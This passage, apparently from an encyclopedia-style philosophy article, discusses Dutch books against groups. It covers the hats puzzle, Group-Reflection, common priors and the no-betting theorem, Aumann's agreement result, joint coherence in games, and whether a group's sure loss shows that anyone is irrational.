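if *P*(*P*′(*X*) ≤ *k*) > 0, then *P*(*X* | *P*′(*X*) ≤ *k*) ≤ *k*.

Your current credence in *X*, on the supposition that your later credence in *X* will be at most *k*, should also be at most *k*. This rule is controversial. In *Reflecting on Diachronic Dutch Books*, Rescorla (2016) describes critics who find it implausible and conclude that something must be wrong with Dutch books across time.

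Bovens and Rabinowicz extend the rule to groups. Group-Reflection holds if, for every member *i*,

if *P*ᵢ(some member *j* has *P*′ⱼ(*X*) ≤ *k*) > 0, then *P*ᵢ(*X* | some member *j* has *P*′ⱼ(*X*) ≤ *k*) ≤ *k*.

Under Group-Reflection, on the supposition that at least one member will later have a credence of at most *k*, every member's credence should be at most *k* now. In the dark, the three women are certain that one of them will soon have credence 1/2 in *A*, so none of them should already have a credence above 1/2, but they all have 3/4.

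A bookie can apparently exploit any group that breaks the rule. Let *L* be the proposition that some member's later credence in *X* will be at most *k*. Suppose a member has credence *z* in *L* and conditional credence *y* in *X* given *L*, where *z* is above 0 and *y* is above *k*. The bookie makes three offers:

- now, he sells her a bet that pays *m* dollars if *X* is true, for *ym*, and refunds her if *L* is false;
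- now, he also sells her a side bet that pays (*y* − *k*)*m* if *L* is true, for *z*(*y* − *k*)*m*;
- later, he offers to buy a bet that pays *m* if *X* is true, for *km*.

| | *L* is true | *L* is false |
|---|---|---|
| Profit on the bets on *X* | (*y* − *k*)*m* | 0 |
| Price of the side bet | *z*(*y* − *k*)*m* | *z*(*y* − *k*)*m* |
| Payout on the side bet | −(*y* − *k*)*m* | 0 |
| **Total** | ***z*(*y* − *k*)*m*** | ***z*(*y* − *k*)*m*** |

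In the hats case *L* is certain, so the bookie doesn't need the side bet. His profit is (3/4 − 1/2) × $4 = $1. The members must also know that the group breaks the rule, because otherwise the bookie would be using information they lack.

### Why the bookie can't count on a seller

*Four Brides for Twelve Brothers* (Bovens 2006) still presented the scheme as a success, through a fairy tale in which a poor mother wins her daughters' dowries by making the same pair of bets with each family of suitors. Anthony Williams then suggested that a player with credence 1/2 might have good reason not to sell.

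Suppose Barbara and Carol will each volunteer to sell if they see matching hats, and not otherwise. Alice sees matching hats and has to decide what to do.

| Alice's choice | All hats match (chance 1/2) | Not all match (chance 1/2) | Expected group payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| Volunteers | +$2 | −$2 | 0 |
| Stays back | +$2, because the others sell | 0, because nobody sells | +$1 |

If she stays back, the group avoids a loss when the hats don't all match, and loses nothing by it when they do. So it is not a Nash equilibrium for players to volunteer only when they see matching hats. A Nash equilibrium is a combination of plans that no player can improve on by changing only her own plan.

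The players also cannot solve the problem by volunteering to sell with some fixed probability *p* when they see matching hats. In *The Puzzle of the Hats* (Bovens and Rabinowicz 2010), the expected group payoff is zero if Alice volunteers and 1 − (1 − *p*)² if she stays back. The second payoff is higher whenever *p* is above zero, so she does better to leave the selling to the others.

But she can't assume that somebody else will sell. If all the hats match, Barbara and Carol are in the same position, and if they reason as she does, nobody sells and the group misses out on $2. Her best choice depends on what the others will do, and theirs depends on what she will do, so the players need a combination of plans in which each plan is best given the others.

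One equilibrium is for all three players to volunteer whatever they see. No player can change the result by staying back, because the other two will volunteer anyway, so the bookie gets his dollar. But if there is even a small chance that the other two will fail to volunteer by mistake, a player who sees one black and one white hat should stay back, because she knows the bet will lose and hers might be the only offer to sell. This equilibrium is therefore not *trembling-hand perfect*, the game theorists' term for an equilibrium that survives small mistakes.

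The equilibrium in which everyone plans to stay back does survive if Barbara and Carol might each volunteer by mistake, with the same small probability whatever they see. When Alice sees matching hats, such a mistake is as likely to win the group $2 as to lose it $2, so staying back has an expected payoff of zero. Volunteering also has an expected payoff of zero, so she has no reason to change her plan. The bookie then has only the bet he sold in the dark, on which he keeps $3 one time in four and loses $1 three times in four.

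Staying back is no better for Alice here than volunteering, so the analysis doesn't prove that nobody will ever sell. In another equilibrium that survives mistakes, Alice volunteers when she sees matching hats, while the others always stay back. The bookie then finds a seller only half the time. Bovens and Rabinowicz need to show only that the bookie can't be sure of finding a seller.

### One bet and several willing sellers

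Alice's credence of 1/2 is correct, but the group loses if its members sell at the price that is fair given that credence. The loss comes from how many members see matching hats.

| Hats | Combinations | People who see matching hats | Group's result if it sells |
|---|---|---|---|
| All match | 2 | 3 in each, 6 in total | +$2 |
| Not all match | 6 | 1 in each, 6 in total | −$2 |

Someone who sees matching hats is equally likely to be in either row. But the bookie buys only one bet in each combination, however many people are willing to sell, and he wins in six of the eight. Somebody always sees matching hats, so a group that sells whenever any member is willing will always sell for $2 a bet that, before anyone saw the hats, it knew was worth $3. The same count helps Ebert's players. Half of all their guesses are wrong, but the wrong guesses come three at a time, so the players lose in only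 two of the eight combinations.

Schwarz, in *The puzzle of the hats*, thinks Bovens and Rabinowicz misdescribe what the bookie is offering. If Alice says yes, she sells the bet only if he picks her. When the hats don't all match, she is the only volunteer and he is certain to pick her. When they do match, she has two rivals and a chance of 1/3. Her expected gain from saying yes is

1/2 × (−$2) + 1/2 × 1/3 × $2 = −$2/3.

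The bookie also picks whom to make an offer to in the dark, but his choice makes no difference there because everyone says yes regardless of the hats. Schwarz adds that the Dutch book would disappear if the bookie had to deal with everyone who said yes. He would sell three bets in the dark. If all the hats matched, he would buy three back and end up with $3, and otherwise he would buy one back and lose $1. The second case is three times as likely, so he would break even on average.

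Schwarz counts only Alice's own winnings and losses, while *Bets on Hats* counts the group's. Bovens and Rabinowicz had analysed both cases in *A Dutch Book for Group Decision-Making?* (2009), and they also got −$2/3 for self-interested players. Alice's decision to volunteer costs the group $1 on average. The figures differ because Alice might be the one who sells when all the hats match. That chance is worth 1/3 of a dollar to her but nothing to the group, because another member would make the winning sale if she didn't.

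A reader commenting on Schwarz's post compared Alice's problem to the winner's curse. When several companies bid for the same oil field, the winner is often the one that overestimated it most. A careful bidder therefore asks what the field is likely to be worth *if* her bid turns out to be the highest. Alice should likewise ask how likely *A* is if the bookie buys from her. By Bayes' theorem, the answer is

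(1/2) / (1/2 + 1/2 × 1/3) = 3/4.

At that credence, she should sell for no less than $3, the price the bookie charged in the dark, so he would make nothing. Rees, in *Why Betting Odds and Credences Come Apart*, reaches the same odds by treating the three players as making one decision, because they all reason alike. If they decide to sell, they lose the bet three times in four.

Schwarz thinks Alice refuses because the offer is a different bet from the one described, so her credences still determine the prices she should accept. Bovens and Rabinowicz conclude instead that the price a person should publicly commit to can differ from her credence. Schwarz's description of the offer is more exact, but his figure of −$2/3 assumes that Barbara and Carol would volunteer if they saw matching hats. If Alice expects them not to volunteer, she learns nothing about the hats from being picked, and the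 offer is worth zero again. Schwarz's calculation shows why the three shouldn't all sell at $2, but working out what they should do instead requires game theory.

Prices can differ from credences for other reasons too. In *Betting Interpretation and the Problem of Interference*, Rabinowicz and Eriksson (2014) mention someone who is confident of falling asleep tonight but would lie awake if she bet on it. A well-informed stranger may also change the credence he is trying to exploit by offering a bet. On their account, the right price depends roughly on how likely the bettor thinks she would be to win if she made the bet, supposing she gets the opportunity. In an example from *A Dutch Book for Group Decision-Making?*, a friend offers to drive into town tomorrow morning and bet on snow for you. Your credence in snow may be 1/2, but his car probably won't start on the cold mornings that usually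 come before snow. You should refuse even though the price matches your credence, because he is more likely to place the bet when you will lose it.

### When the bookie pays more

The bookie could raise his offer from $2 to $8/3, or about $2.67, and still hope to keep 33 cents. Bovens and Rabinowicz show that he still wouldn't have a sure profit. At this price, a sale earns the group $2.67 if all the hats match and costs it $1.33 if they don't. If the others never volunteer, Alice should sell when she sees matching hats, because the sale is worth 67 cents on average. But if the others are sure to volunteer when they see matching hats, she can raise the expected payoff from 67 cents to $1.33 by staying back.

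If all three must follow the same plan, the solution is for each to volunteer with a probability *p* that makes the two choices equally good:

4/3 × (2*p* − *p*²) = 2/3, which gives *p* = 1 − 1/√2 ≈ 0.29.

If the players can talk beforehand, they do better by appointing one of them to sell when she sees matching hats. Players who cared only about their own winnings would volunteer more often, with probability 0.63.

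| Who volunteers on seeing matching hats | Group's expected gain, judged in the dark | Chance that the bookie finds a seller |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone, for certain | −$0.33 | 100% |
| Everyone, with probability 0.63 | 0 | 71% |
| Everyone, with probability 0.29 | +$0.14 | 38% |
| One appointed seller | +$0.33 | 50% |

By competing with each other, the self-interested players eliminate the whole gain. Bovens and Rabinowicz compare them to fishermen who send out so many boats that they can barely make a living.

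Raising the price further doesn't help the bookie. Self-interested players who see matching hats are all certain to volunteer only if he pays at least $3, the amount he charged for the first bet. Players who care about the group are all certain to volunteer only if he pays at least $4, since at any lower price each of them could spare the group a possible loss by not volunteering.

Such groups can also protect themselves for a more general reason. *For Learning in Symmetric Teams, Local Optima are Global Nash Equilibria* (2022) proves a theorem about games in which all players receive the same payoff. If the players use matching plans and no small change that keeps the plans matching would improve the payoff, then no player can improve it by changing her plan alone. So the best shared plan is always an equilibrium. Since the players can get a payoff of zero by refusing every bet, the best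 shared plan has an expected payoff of at least zero by their starting beliefs. It therefore can't be a plan that loses money however things turn out, because the expected payoff of such a plan would be negative.

The theorem doesn't guarantee that the players will find the best plan. At the original price of $2, volunteering no matter what they see is also an equilibrium, and it costs them $1 every time.

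Voters with a common aim can face the same problem. In an example from *The Puzzle of the Hats*, members of an expedition search a rainforest for okapis and then vote on whether there are any. Okapis are hard to find but easy to recognise, so a member who thinks she saw one is probably right, while a member who saw none has learned little. Her vote matters only if the others are evenly split, and in that case many of them probably saw okapis. So it seems she should vote yes even though she saw none. But if everyone reasons this way, they will all vote yes even when the forest has no okapis. Bovens and Rabinowicz suggest that members who saw none should vote yes with a certain probability, or that the group should require fewer yes votes and let people vote according to what they saw.

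### Where the argument still works

Strategic reasoning doesn't protect a group if only one member could be willing to sell. She has no reason to leave the sale to someone else, and she learns nothing about the bet from being picked. Bovens and Rabinowicz accept that the Dutch book succeeds in such cases, including that of Christensen's couple.

But if the members start with the same beliefs and update correctly, a group with only one possible seller can't break Group-Reflection in the first place. Let *L*ⱼ be the proposition that member *j*'s later credence in *X* will be at most *k*. Since *j* updates correctly from the shared starting credences *P*,

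*P*(*X* and *L*ⱼ) ≤ *k* × *P*(*L*ⱼ).

If no two members can be willing to sell at once, the propositions *L*ⱼ exclude one another. Summing the inequality over all members then gives *P*(*X* and *L*) ≤ *k* × *P*(*L*), as Group-Reflection requires. The hats group violates Group-Reflection only because its possible sellers overlap. Each woman has a 1/2 chance of seeing matching hats, and the three chances add up to 1.5, which would be impossible if the events excluded one another. The version of the argument that still works therefore applies only to people who start with different beliefs or don't trust one another to reason well.

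Bovens and Rabinowicz think Group-Reflection is implausible as a general rule, because you would have to defer to members who reason badly or know less than you do. The rule still fails if it is limited to good reasoners who share your starting beliefs and will know at least as much as you know now. With the lights on, all three women know more than they did in the dark, but they were right to have credence 3/4 in the dark.

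The authors therefore add a condition. Let *R*(*i*) be the people whom member *i* considers rational and who she thinks share her starting beliefs. Let *G*(*i*) be those in *R*(*i*) who, she believes, will have all the evidence she has now and all the evidence that anyone else in *R*(*i*) will have later. Restricted Group-Reflection is:

if *P*ᵢ(some *j* in *G*(*i*) has *P*′ⱼ(*X*) ≤ *k*) > 0, then *P*ᵢ(*X* | some *j* in *G*(*i*) has *P*′ⱼ(*X*) ≤ *k*) ≤ *k*.

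Nobody in the hats story qualifies, because each woman doesn't know the colour of her own hat, which the other two do know. The restricted rule is easy to accept, but it rarely applies. Any two people who qualify must have the same evidence, so the rule in effect requires members to defer to a single fully informed opinion.

Christensen had used the unrestricted rule to cast doubt on Dutch books across time in general, since they seem to support even the absurd demand that spouses defer to each other. Bovens and Rabinowicz reply that a Dutch book against people who break a rule never proves that the rule is right. Suppose a rule required everyone to have credence 0.9 in logical truths. A bookie can exploit someone who breaks it by having credence 0.95, but she should fix this by moving to 1. Someone with credence 1 also breaks the rule, and no bookie can exploit her, which shows that the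 rule is wrong. The hats case counts against unrestricted Group-Reflection in the same way, because the three women break it and the bookie still can't be sure of a profit.

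## When is a group safe from every such set of bets?

A group whose members know different things is safe if all their credences could have come from the same starting credences, provided they also consider what each offer tells them. Requiring such a group to agree would be too strict, because people who learn different things should often end up with different credences, as the three women in hats did. When members choose actions that affect one another, the test changes again, but it still depends on whether everything the members do makes sense under a single probability function.

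### What each member knows

Suppose a referee draws a number from 1 to 5. Anna learns only whether it is 3 or lower, and Ben learns only whether it is 2 or lower. Economists call each possible number a *state*. Anna's information divides the states into {1, 2, 3} and {4, 5}, and Ben's divides them into {1, 2} and {3, 4, 5}. Each division is called a *knowledge partition*. A person knows which set in her partition contains the true state, but she can't tell apart the states within that set.

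If Anna started out thinking the five numbers equally likely, she now has credence 1/3 in each of 1, 2 and 3, or 1/2 in each of 4 and 5, depending on what she learned. If Ben started in the same way, he now has 1/2 in each of 1 and 2, or 1/3 in each of 3, 4 and 5. Hellman and Pintér (2024) give this example in *Three Variations on Money Pump, Common Prior, and Trade*, and then change Anna's starting credences to 1/6 in each of 1, 2 and 3, and 1/4 in each of 4 and 5. After learning, she has exactly the same credences as before the change. She and Ben now start out disagreeing, but they would accept and refuse the same bets as if they had started out agreeing.

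A *common prior* is a single probability function from which everyone's present credences could have come by learning, even if they didn't. Whether a group has one therefore depends only on its members' present credences, including those they would have had in the other states.

Anna and Ben have a common prior, but a bookie who can see their prices may still take money from them if they are careless. Consider a ticket that pays 1 if the number is 1 or 2.

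| Number | Anna's price | Ben's price | What the bookie does | Profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 or 2 | 2/3 | 1 | Buys from Anna, sells to Ben | 1/3 |
| 3 | 2/3 | 0 | Sells to Anna, buys from Ben | 2/3 |
| 4 or 5 | 0 | 0 | Nothing | 0 |

All of the bookie's profit comes from Anna. The bookie buys from her only when Ben is sure the ticket will win, and sells to her only when Ben is sure it will lose. If she understands how the bookie chooses, she will refuse to trade at 2/3, just as the women in hats had reason not to sell. The theorem about common priors covers only deals whose terms are fixed in advance for every state, so it excludes profits of this kind.

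### The no-betting theorem

A *bet* among the members is a list of what each of them receives or pays in each state, with the amounts in each state adding up to zero. A common prior exists exactly when there is no bet that every member expects to gain from in every state, given what she would know there. Stephen Morris and Yossi Feinberg proved this theorem independently in the 1990s, and *Common Priors and Separation of Convex Sets* (Samet 1998) gives a proof little more than a page long.

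A bookie can turn any bet of this kind into a Dutch book. If there are finitely many states, the smallest gain any member ever expects is positive. The bookie arranges the bet and charges each member a little less than that amount. Every member still expects to gain, the payments between members cancel, and the bookie keeps the fees in every state.

If the members have a common prior, no such bet can exist, for much the same reason that a bookie can't exploit a group that satisfies Consensus. Averaged over everything the members might learn, the bet would have a positive expected value for each of them under that prior. But the payments add up to zero, so their expected values must too.

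For a case without a common prior, suppose the referee draws a number from 1 to 4. Anna learns whether it is low (1 or 2) or high (3 or 4), and thinks the two remaining numbers are equally likely. Ben learns whether it is at an end (1 or 4) or in the middle (2 or 3). He thinks 1 and 4 are equally likely if it is at an end, but is certain that it is 2 if it is in the middle.

Anna's credences require a prior that gives 1 and 2 the same probability, and likewise 3 and 4. Ben's require the same probability for 1 and 4, so all four must be equal. But Ben's also require 3 to have probability zero. All four probabilities would then be zero, which is impossible.

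To find the bet, let *f*₁, *f*₂, *f*₃ and *f*₄ be the amounts Ben pays Anna if 1, 2, 3 or 4 comes up, where a negative amount means that she pays him. She expects to gain if *f*₁ + *f*₂ > 0 and *f*₃ + *f*₄ > 0. He expects to gain if *f*₁ + *f*₄ < 0 and *f*₂ < 0. If *f*₂ is −1, then *f*₁ must be more than 1, such as 2. Then *f*₄ must be less than −2, such as −3, and *f*₃ must be more than 3, such as 4.

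| Number | Anna receives | Ben receives | Anna expects | Ben expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | −2 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 2 | −1 | 1 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 3 | 4 | −4 | 0.50 | 1 |
| 4 | −3 | 3 | 0.50 | 0.50 |

A bookie who charges each of them 0.40 to take part makes 0.80 whatever the number is. If Ben had instead thought 2 and 3 equally likely, he would have needed *f*₂ + *f*₃ < 0. The four conditions would then have required *f*₁ to be greater than itself, so no bet would have worked. The pair would then have had a common prior that gives each number probability 1/4.

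Samet explains this geometrically. The priors that fit a person's credences are the weighted averages of the credences she might have after learning. Anna's priors form one line segment and Ben's form another. The segments don't meet, so a flat boundary separates them, and the numbers that define it are the payments in the bet. If nobody learns anything, each segment shrinks to a point and a common prior exists only if the points coincide, which is the Consensus theorem for people who have credences in everything.

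Hellman and Samet show in *How Common Are Common Priors?* that how often we should expect people to have a common prior depends on how finely their knowledge divides the states. Suppose the *n* members of a group have no common knowledge beyond the list of possible states. Their partitions then contain at most (*n* − 1) × (number of states) + 1 sets in total. If the total reaches that maximum, the members have a common prior whatever their credences are. Otherwise, a common prior is a coincidence that an arbitrarily small change in somebody's credences can destroy.

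In the four-number case the maximum is five, but Anna and Ben have only two sets each. If Anna could also tell 1 from 2, they would reach five and be safe, even with Ben's odd certainty about 2. The bets would then require both of them to expect a gain on 2 by itself, which is impossible because one pays the other. In the five-number case the total is four and the maximum is six, so their common prior is a coincidence and would disappear if Anna thought 1 even slightly more likely than 2.

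### Agreeing to disagree

The no-betting theorem is closely related to an earlier result by the game theorist Robert Aumann. In *Agreeing to Disagree* (1976), he proved that if two people have the same prior, and their present credences in a proposition are common knowledge, then those credences are equal. Two people have *common knowledge* of something if both know it, each knows that the other knows it, each knows that the other knows that, and so on.

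Suppose it is common knowledge that Anna's credence in the proposition is *a* and Ben's is *b*. Then both know they are in a certain set of states, and in every state in that set her credence is *a* and his is *b*. This set is made up of whole sets from Anna's partition. Her credence is *a* on each of them, so the prior, conditional on the whole set, also gives the proposition probability *a*. The same argument with Ben's partition gives *b*, so *a* = *b*.

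In the five-number case, Anna and Ben can disagree about whether the number is 1 or 2 because Anna doesn't know Ben's credence. Once he tells her, she adopts it. *Deludedly Agreeing to Agree* (2013) derives Aumann's theorem from the no-betting theorem. If *a* were greater than *b* and both were common knowledge, Ben could sell Anna a ticket at a price between *a* and *b*, and each would expect to gain.

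The converse of Aumann's theorem is false. People may lack a common prior without ever having common knowledge that they disagree about a proposition. In the four-number case, for every proposition that could be either true or false, at least one of Anna's and Ben's credences depends on the number. They still lose to the bookie, because his bet pays different amounts on different numbers. They commonly know that she expects the payments to favour her and he expects them to favour him.

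### Three kinds of common prior

A common prior does not protect a group in states to which it gives probability zero. Suppose Anna and Ben both learn whether the number is low or high. If it is low, both think 1 and 2 equally likely. If it is high, Anna thinks 3 and 4 equally likely, but Ben is certain of 3. They have a common prior, which gives 1 and 2 probability 1/2 each and 3 and 4 probability zero. But if the number turns out to be high, the bookie can arrange a bet in which Ben pays Anna 2 if it is 4 and Anna pays Ben 1 if it is 3. Both expect to gain, so the bookie can charge them fees.

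Hellman and Pintér therefore distinguish three kinds of common prior, each with its own kind of bet. Their definitions use self-contained sets of states. A set is self-contained if, in each of its states, every member of the group is certain that the true state is in the set.

| Common prior | Where its probability must be positive | Bet that exists exactly when there is no such prior |
|---|---|---|
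| Ordinary | No further condition | Everyone expects a gain in every state |
| Universal | On every self-contained set | Everyone expects a gain throughout some self-contained set |
| Strong | On everything that any member could learn | Nobody ever expects a loss, and somebody in some state expects a gain |

A universal common prior would protect Anna and Ben from the bet on high numbers, but it could still leave them open to a bet on which the bookie might profit and couldn't lose. Suppose Anna learns whether the number is 1, 4 or in between. Ben learns whether it is low or high, and is certain that it is 1 if low and 4 if high. The prior that gives 1 and 4 probability 1/2 each is universal. But Ben would promise Anna a dollar if the number is 2 or 3, and ask nothing in return, because he is sure that it is neither. The bookie could get the same promise. The coherent person who pays 1 for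 a rain ticket because she is certain of rain has the same weakness. A strong common prior rules out this kind of bet.

Hellman and Pintér also connect each kind of prior with a money pump, though they use the term for a probability function instead of a series of trades. The probability function of an outsider who has learned nothing is a money pump if there are payments that no member ever expects to lose by accepting, but which he expects to cost the members money in total. Every probability function is either a common prior or a money pump, so if a group has no common prior, an outsider can expect to profit from it whatever he believes. In the four-number case, Anna and Ben lose a total of 0.80 in every state if each pays a 0.40 fee on their bet, so the outsider's credences make no difference. The universal and strong versions apply the same test only to functions that meet the conditions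 in the table.

Hellman and Pintér say that which kind of prior matters depends on what a modeller wants to rule out. For ruling out a Dutch book, the ordinary prior matters, because the bookie can profit in every state only if there isn't one.

*Consistent Beliefs without Common Prior* (Hellman and Pintér, 2025) extends the equivalence in the table's last row to infinitely many states, but only by replacing the strong common prior with a more abstract condition. The paper describes two pairs of people with the same set of common priors. Only one pair would accept a bet of the kind in that row, so common priors don't always determine whether a group would accept such a bet. Hellman and Pintér therefore prefer to speak of "consistency of beliefs".

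### When members choose their own actions

So far the members have bet on things they can't control. In a game, each player's result depends on what the others do, and her choice reveals something about what she expects of them. Nau and McCardle (1990) use this in *Coherent Behavior in Noncooperative Games* to extend de Finetti's idea of coherence to a group of players.

Suppose a player could choose *j* or *k* and chooses *j*. Write *u*(*j*, *t*) for her payoff when the others do *t*. By choosing *j*, she shows that she expects it to do at least as well as *k*. She should therefore also accept a side bet that pays her

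*u*(*j*, *t*) − *u*(*k*, *t*)

and applies only if she plays *j*. An observer, who takes the part of the bookie, decides beforehand how much to stake on each side bet. Nau and McCardle imagine her giving each player sealed envelopes, one for each available choice. After the game, each player opens the envelope for the choice she made and settles the bets inside.

An outcome of the game is *jointly coherent* if no combination of side bets available to the observer makes her a profit in that outcome without risking a loss in another. Every game has at least one such outcome, so the players can always avoid being exploited by choosing one.

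Nau and McCardle take an example from the economist Douglas Bernheim, in which the players try to outguess each other. One picks a row and the other a column. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first.

| | Left | Centre | Right |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Top** | 0, 7 | 2, 5 | 7, 0 |
| **Middle** | 5, 2 | 3, 3 | 5, 2 |
| **Bottom** | 7, 0 | 2, 5 | 0, 7 |

The row player may choose top because she expects right, and the column player may choose left because he expects top. Each choice is sensible given the player's expectations, and neither player need abandon those expectations, however long they think about the other's reasoning. Top is the best reply to right, right to bottom, bottom to left, and left to top, so the chain of reasons returns to where it started.

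But the observer can place one unit on every side bet that compares an outer row or column with the alternatives. If the players choose top and left, the row player pays the observer 12, because she would have got 5 more from middle and 7 more from bottom. The observer pays the column player 9, because he got 2 more than he would have from centre and 7 more than from right. That leaves the observer with 3, and she makes the same at every other corner of the table. She makes 1 if just one player makes an outer choice, and breaks even only if they choose middle and centre, the one jointly coherent outcome. At the corners she profits as Christensen's bookie does, because the players are in effect betting on different views of what will happen.

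The outcomes that pass the test are linked to an idea of Aumann's. A *correlated equilibrium* is a probability function over the outcomes of a game that gives no player a reason to depart from it. Imagine a referee who draws an outcome at random using this function and privately tells each player her own part in it. If the others will do as they were told, she can't expect to gain by doing something else. In symbols, for each player and any two of her choices *j* and *k*,

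Σ π(*j*, *t*) × [*u*(*j*, *t*) − *u*(*k*, *t*)] ≥ 0,

where π is the probability function and the sum is over everything the others might do. A Nash equilibrium is the special case in which the players' choices are statistically independent. Nau (2025), in *Arbitrage and Rational Decisions*, gives the example of a couple who want to spend the evening together, though he prefers boxing and she prefers ballet. Tossing a coin to decide is a correlated equilibrium but not a Nash equilibrium, because the coin makes their choices match.

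Nau and McCardle proved that an outcome is jointly coherent exactly when some correlated equilibrium gives it positive probability. The brackets in the formula contain the payoffs of the side bets, so in a correlated equilibrium every side bet has an expected value of zero or more for the player. The observer's expected profit is therefore zero or less, so if she can't lose in any outcome, she can't gain in one that has positive probability. The converse follows from the same kind of duality between linear inequalities as the formula for group exposure.

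In 1987, Aumann derived correlated equilibrium by assuming that rational players have a common prior. Nau and McCardle assume only that players avoid losing money to the observer, and derive the common prior from that. *Joint Coherence in Games of Incomplete Information* (Nau 1992) extends the result to players who also have private information.

The shared probabilities in these results describe the players' prices, which may differ from their beliefs. Nau and McCardle (1991), in *Arbitrage, Rationality, and Equilibrium*, point out that the price a person will pay for a small bet also depends on how much she values extra money in each state. The husband in Christensen's example has credence 0.25 in rain. If a dollar were worth three times as much to him on a wet day as on a dry one, he would price a rain ticket at 0.50, like his wife, and the bookie could not profit from their disagreement.

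### Cooperation can be incoherent

In the prisoner's dilemma, two players each choose whether to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one cooperates, she gets 0 and the defector gets 5. Each player therefore gets more by defecting, whatever the other does.

A player who cooperates therefore accepts a side bet she is certain to lose. The bet pays her 3 − 5 = −2 if the other player also cooperates and 0 − 1 = −1 if the other player defects. The observer takes one unit of this bet with each player.

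| Choices | Payoffs from the game | Observer collects | Payoffs after side bets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both cooperate | 3 and 3 | 2 from each | 1 and 1 |
| One cooperates | 0 and 5 | 1 from the cooperator | −1 and 5 |
| Both defect | 1 and 1 | Nothing | 1 and 1 |

Only mutual defection is jointly coherent. It has probability 1 in the only correlated equilibrium, because any player told to cooperate would gain by defecting. But if no observer bets against them, players who cooperate with each other end up with three times as much as players who defect. Even after paying an observer, the cooperators are no worse off than the defectors, though they would be if the stakes were larger.

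So a group can avoid this kind of exploitation and still do badly. Nau (2008) explains in *Notes for class #5* that the side bets depend only on how a player's own choices compare with each other, not on how much she cares about what the other player does. Suppose we gave each player an extra 5 whenever the other one defected. Mutual defection would then pay 6 each, mutual cooperation would still pay 3, and a player who chose differently from the other would get 5. Mutual defection would now be the best outcome for both players, but the side bets would be unchanged. Joint coherence is therefore the same test in both games, even though mutual defection wastes most of what the players could have had in the first and is ideal in the second.

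A cooperator might also have good reason to turn down the side bet, which compares her two choices while holding the other player's choice fixed. Frahm (2015), in *A Note on Correlated Equilibrium and Bayesian Rationality*, imagines the two prisoners sitting together with their lawyer, so that each sees what the other decides. If defecting would make the other prisoner defect too, each is choosing between payoffs of 3 and 1, and cooperating is rational. But players who can respond to each other are no longer playing the original game. Frahm's case therefore limits where the comparison applies, but doesn't show that it is wrong for players who choose separately.

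To the objection that there is usually no market in side bets, Nau and McCardle reply that game theorists already assume the players know one another's payoffs exactly, and that this assumption is doubtful if the players can't even imagine betting on those payoffs. That is a fair reply to other game theorists, but it doesn't give two cooperators a reason to give up 2 each to protect themselves from an observer when there isn't one.

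Mutual defection also lets an outsider profit if the players can sign binding contracts. He could offer to enforce cooperation for a fee, and each player would gain by paying anything up to 2. Nau argues more generally, in *Imprecise Probabilities in Noncooperative Games*, that if everyone can see that a group is wasting an opportunity, and deals cost little to arrange, the waste is itself a chance for riskless profit. The outsider could take almost as much from two defectors as the observer takes from two cooperators, but the defectors would end up slightly richer from the deal.

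## Does a Dutch book against a group show that anyone is irrational?

A sure loss to a group is a sign of irrationality only if the members care about what they lose together and had some way of avoiding it. Several philosophers have reached a version of this view by thinking about Christensen's example of a couple. Christensen himself wanted to show that a Dutch book spread over two people, or over two days, proves nothing about how anyone should reason.

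### From two people to two days

Christensen objects to the Dutch book strategy against people who plan to update by something other than the standard rule, though he doesn't object to Dutch books against one person at one time. If the bookie placed the later bets in that strategy with somebody else, the two bettors would lose money between them, but nobody would conclude that they were irrational. A husband and wife can rationally disagree about the weather, even if they share a bank account. Christensen infers that the same loss to one person over two days doesn't show that she was irrational either.

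He treats a Dutch book at a single time differently because all of its bets come from one set of credences. As Easwaran and Stern explain his view, the other kinds count against the bettors only if separate sets of credences ought to accept or refuse bets jointly, and he doubts that they ought to.

Forgetting gives him some support. Miller describes an example by the philosopher W. J. Talbott in which a woman knows what she ate for breakfast today and expects to have forgotten it in a year. Suppose her credence that she ate porridge is 0.99 now and will be 0.20 then. A bookie can sell her a ticket on porridge for 0.99 today, buy it back for 0.20 next year, and keep 0.79. Everyone forgets breakfasts, and it would be odd to call everyone irrational for it.

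Miller disagrees with Christensen about which Dutch books show irrationality. Computer scientists speak of a *Byzantine fault* when part of a system gives out wrong values and nothing in the system detects the error. The name comes from a puzzle about generals who must agree on a plan although some of them may be traitors. If messages can be forged, loyal generals can be sure of agreeing despite one traitor only if there are at least four generals in all. Two people who add up a restaurant bill and get different totals are worse off. One of them has probably made a mistake, but with nobody else to ask, they can't tell which. If they split the difference, they are assuming that both made mistakes that exactly cancel. Miller argues that such uncorrected faults underlie every sort of Dutch book, whether the conflicting numbers belong to one person at one time, one person at two times or two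 people. If so, there is no principled reason to count only the single-person, single-time kind as irrational.

The restaurant bill has one right answer, which both diners could work out from the same piece of paper. But the couple may disagree about rain because the husband heard a forecast that his wife missed, just as each woman in the hats story saw something the others didn't. In that case, neither spouse has made an error. Miller's argument makes it harder to treat a person on two different days as no more connected than two people. But it doesn't show that the couple is irrational, and Miller concludes that an agent free of all such faults is not a standard for human beings.

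### Why care about a joint loss?

Suppose one stranger is certain that a coin will land heads and another is certain that it will land tails. A bookie charges each of them $100 for a ticket that pays $100 if they are right, so he makes $100 however the coin lands. Rosa then bets him $5 at even odds that the sun will rise tomorrow. Her bet is excellent, but she can win at most $5, so the three of them together are certain to lose at least $95. In this way, almost anyone who bets belongs to some group that a bookie has exploited. If belonging to such a group were a fault, Rosa could avoid it only by never betting while people like the two strangers are around.

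A member of the group has no reason to care what she and two strangers lose in total. She might care if they were her business partners, because an outsider who sees that partners can't act together can take money they could have kept. She might also pay attention to a disagreement because the other person may know something she doesn't. Christensen's later work treats disagreement with an equally competent person as a reason for concern. But that reason depends on how good the other person's judgment is, and it would be just as strong if there were no bookie.

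In 1991, the philosopher Donald Gillies had already limited the argument to groups whose members have a shared purpose and good lines of communication. He held that these members should agree on their credences, since otherwise someone betting against them can guarantee that the group loses money. He called the credence on which such a group agrees an *intersubjective probability*, and he thought the probabilities scientists use to judge how well evidence supports a theory should be understood this way. Kopec (2017), in *A New Group Dutch Book Argument*, repairs Gillies's argument and then examines what further assumptions it needs to establish what a group of inquirers ought to do. With these assumptions, the argument applies to fewer groups than Gillies intended.

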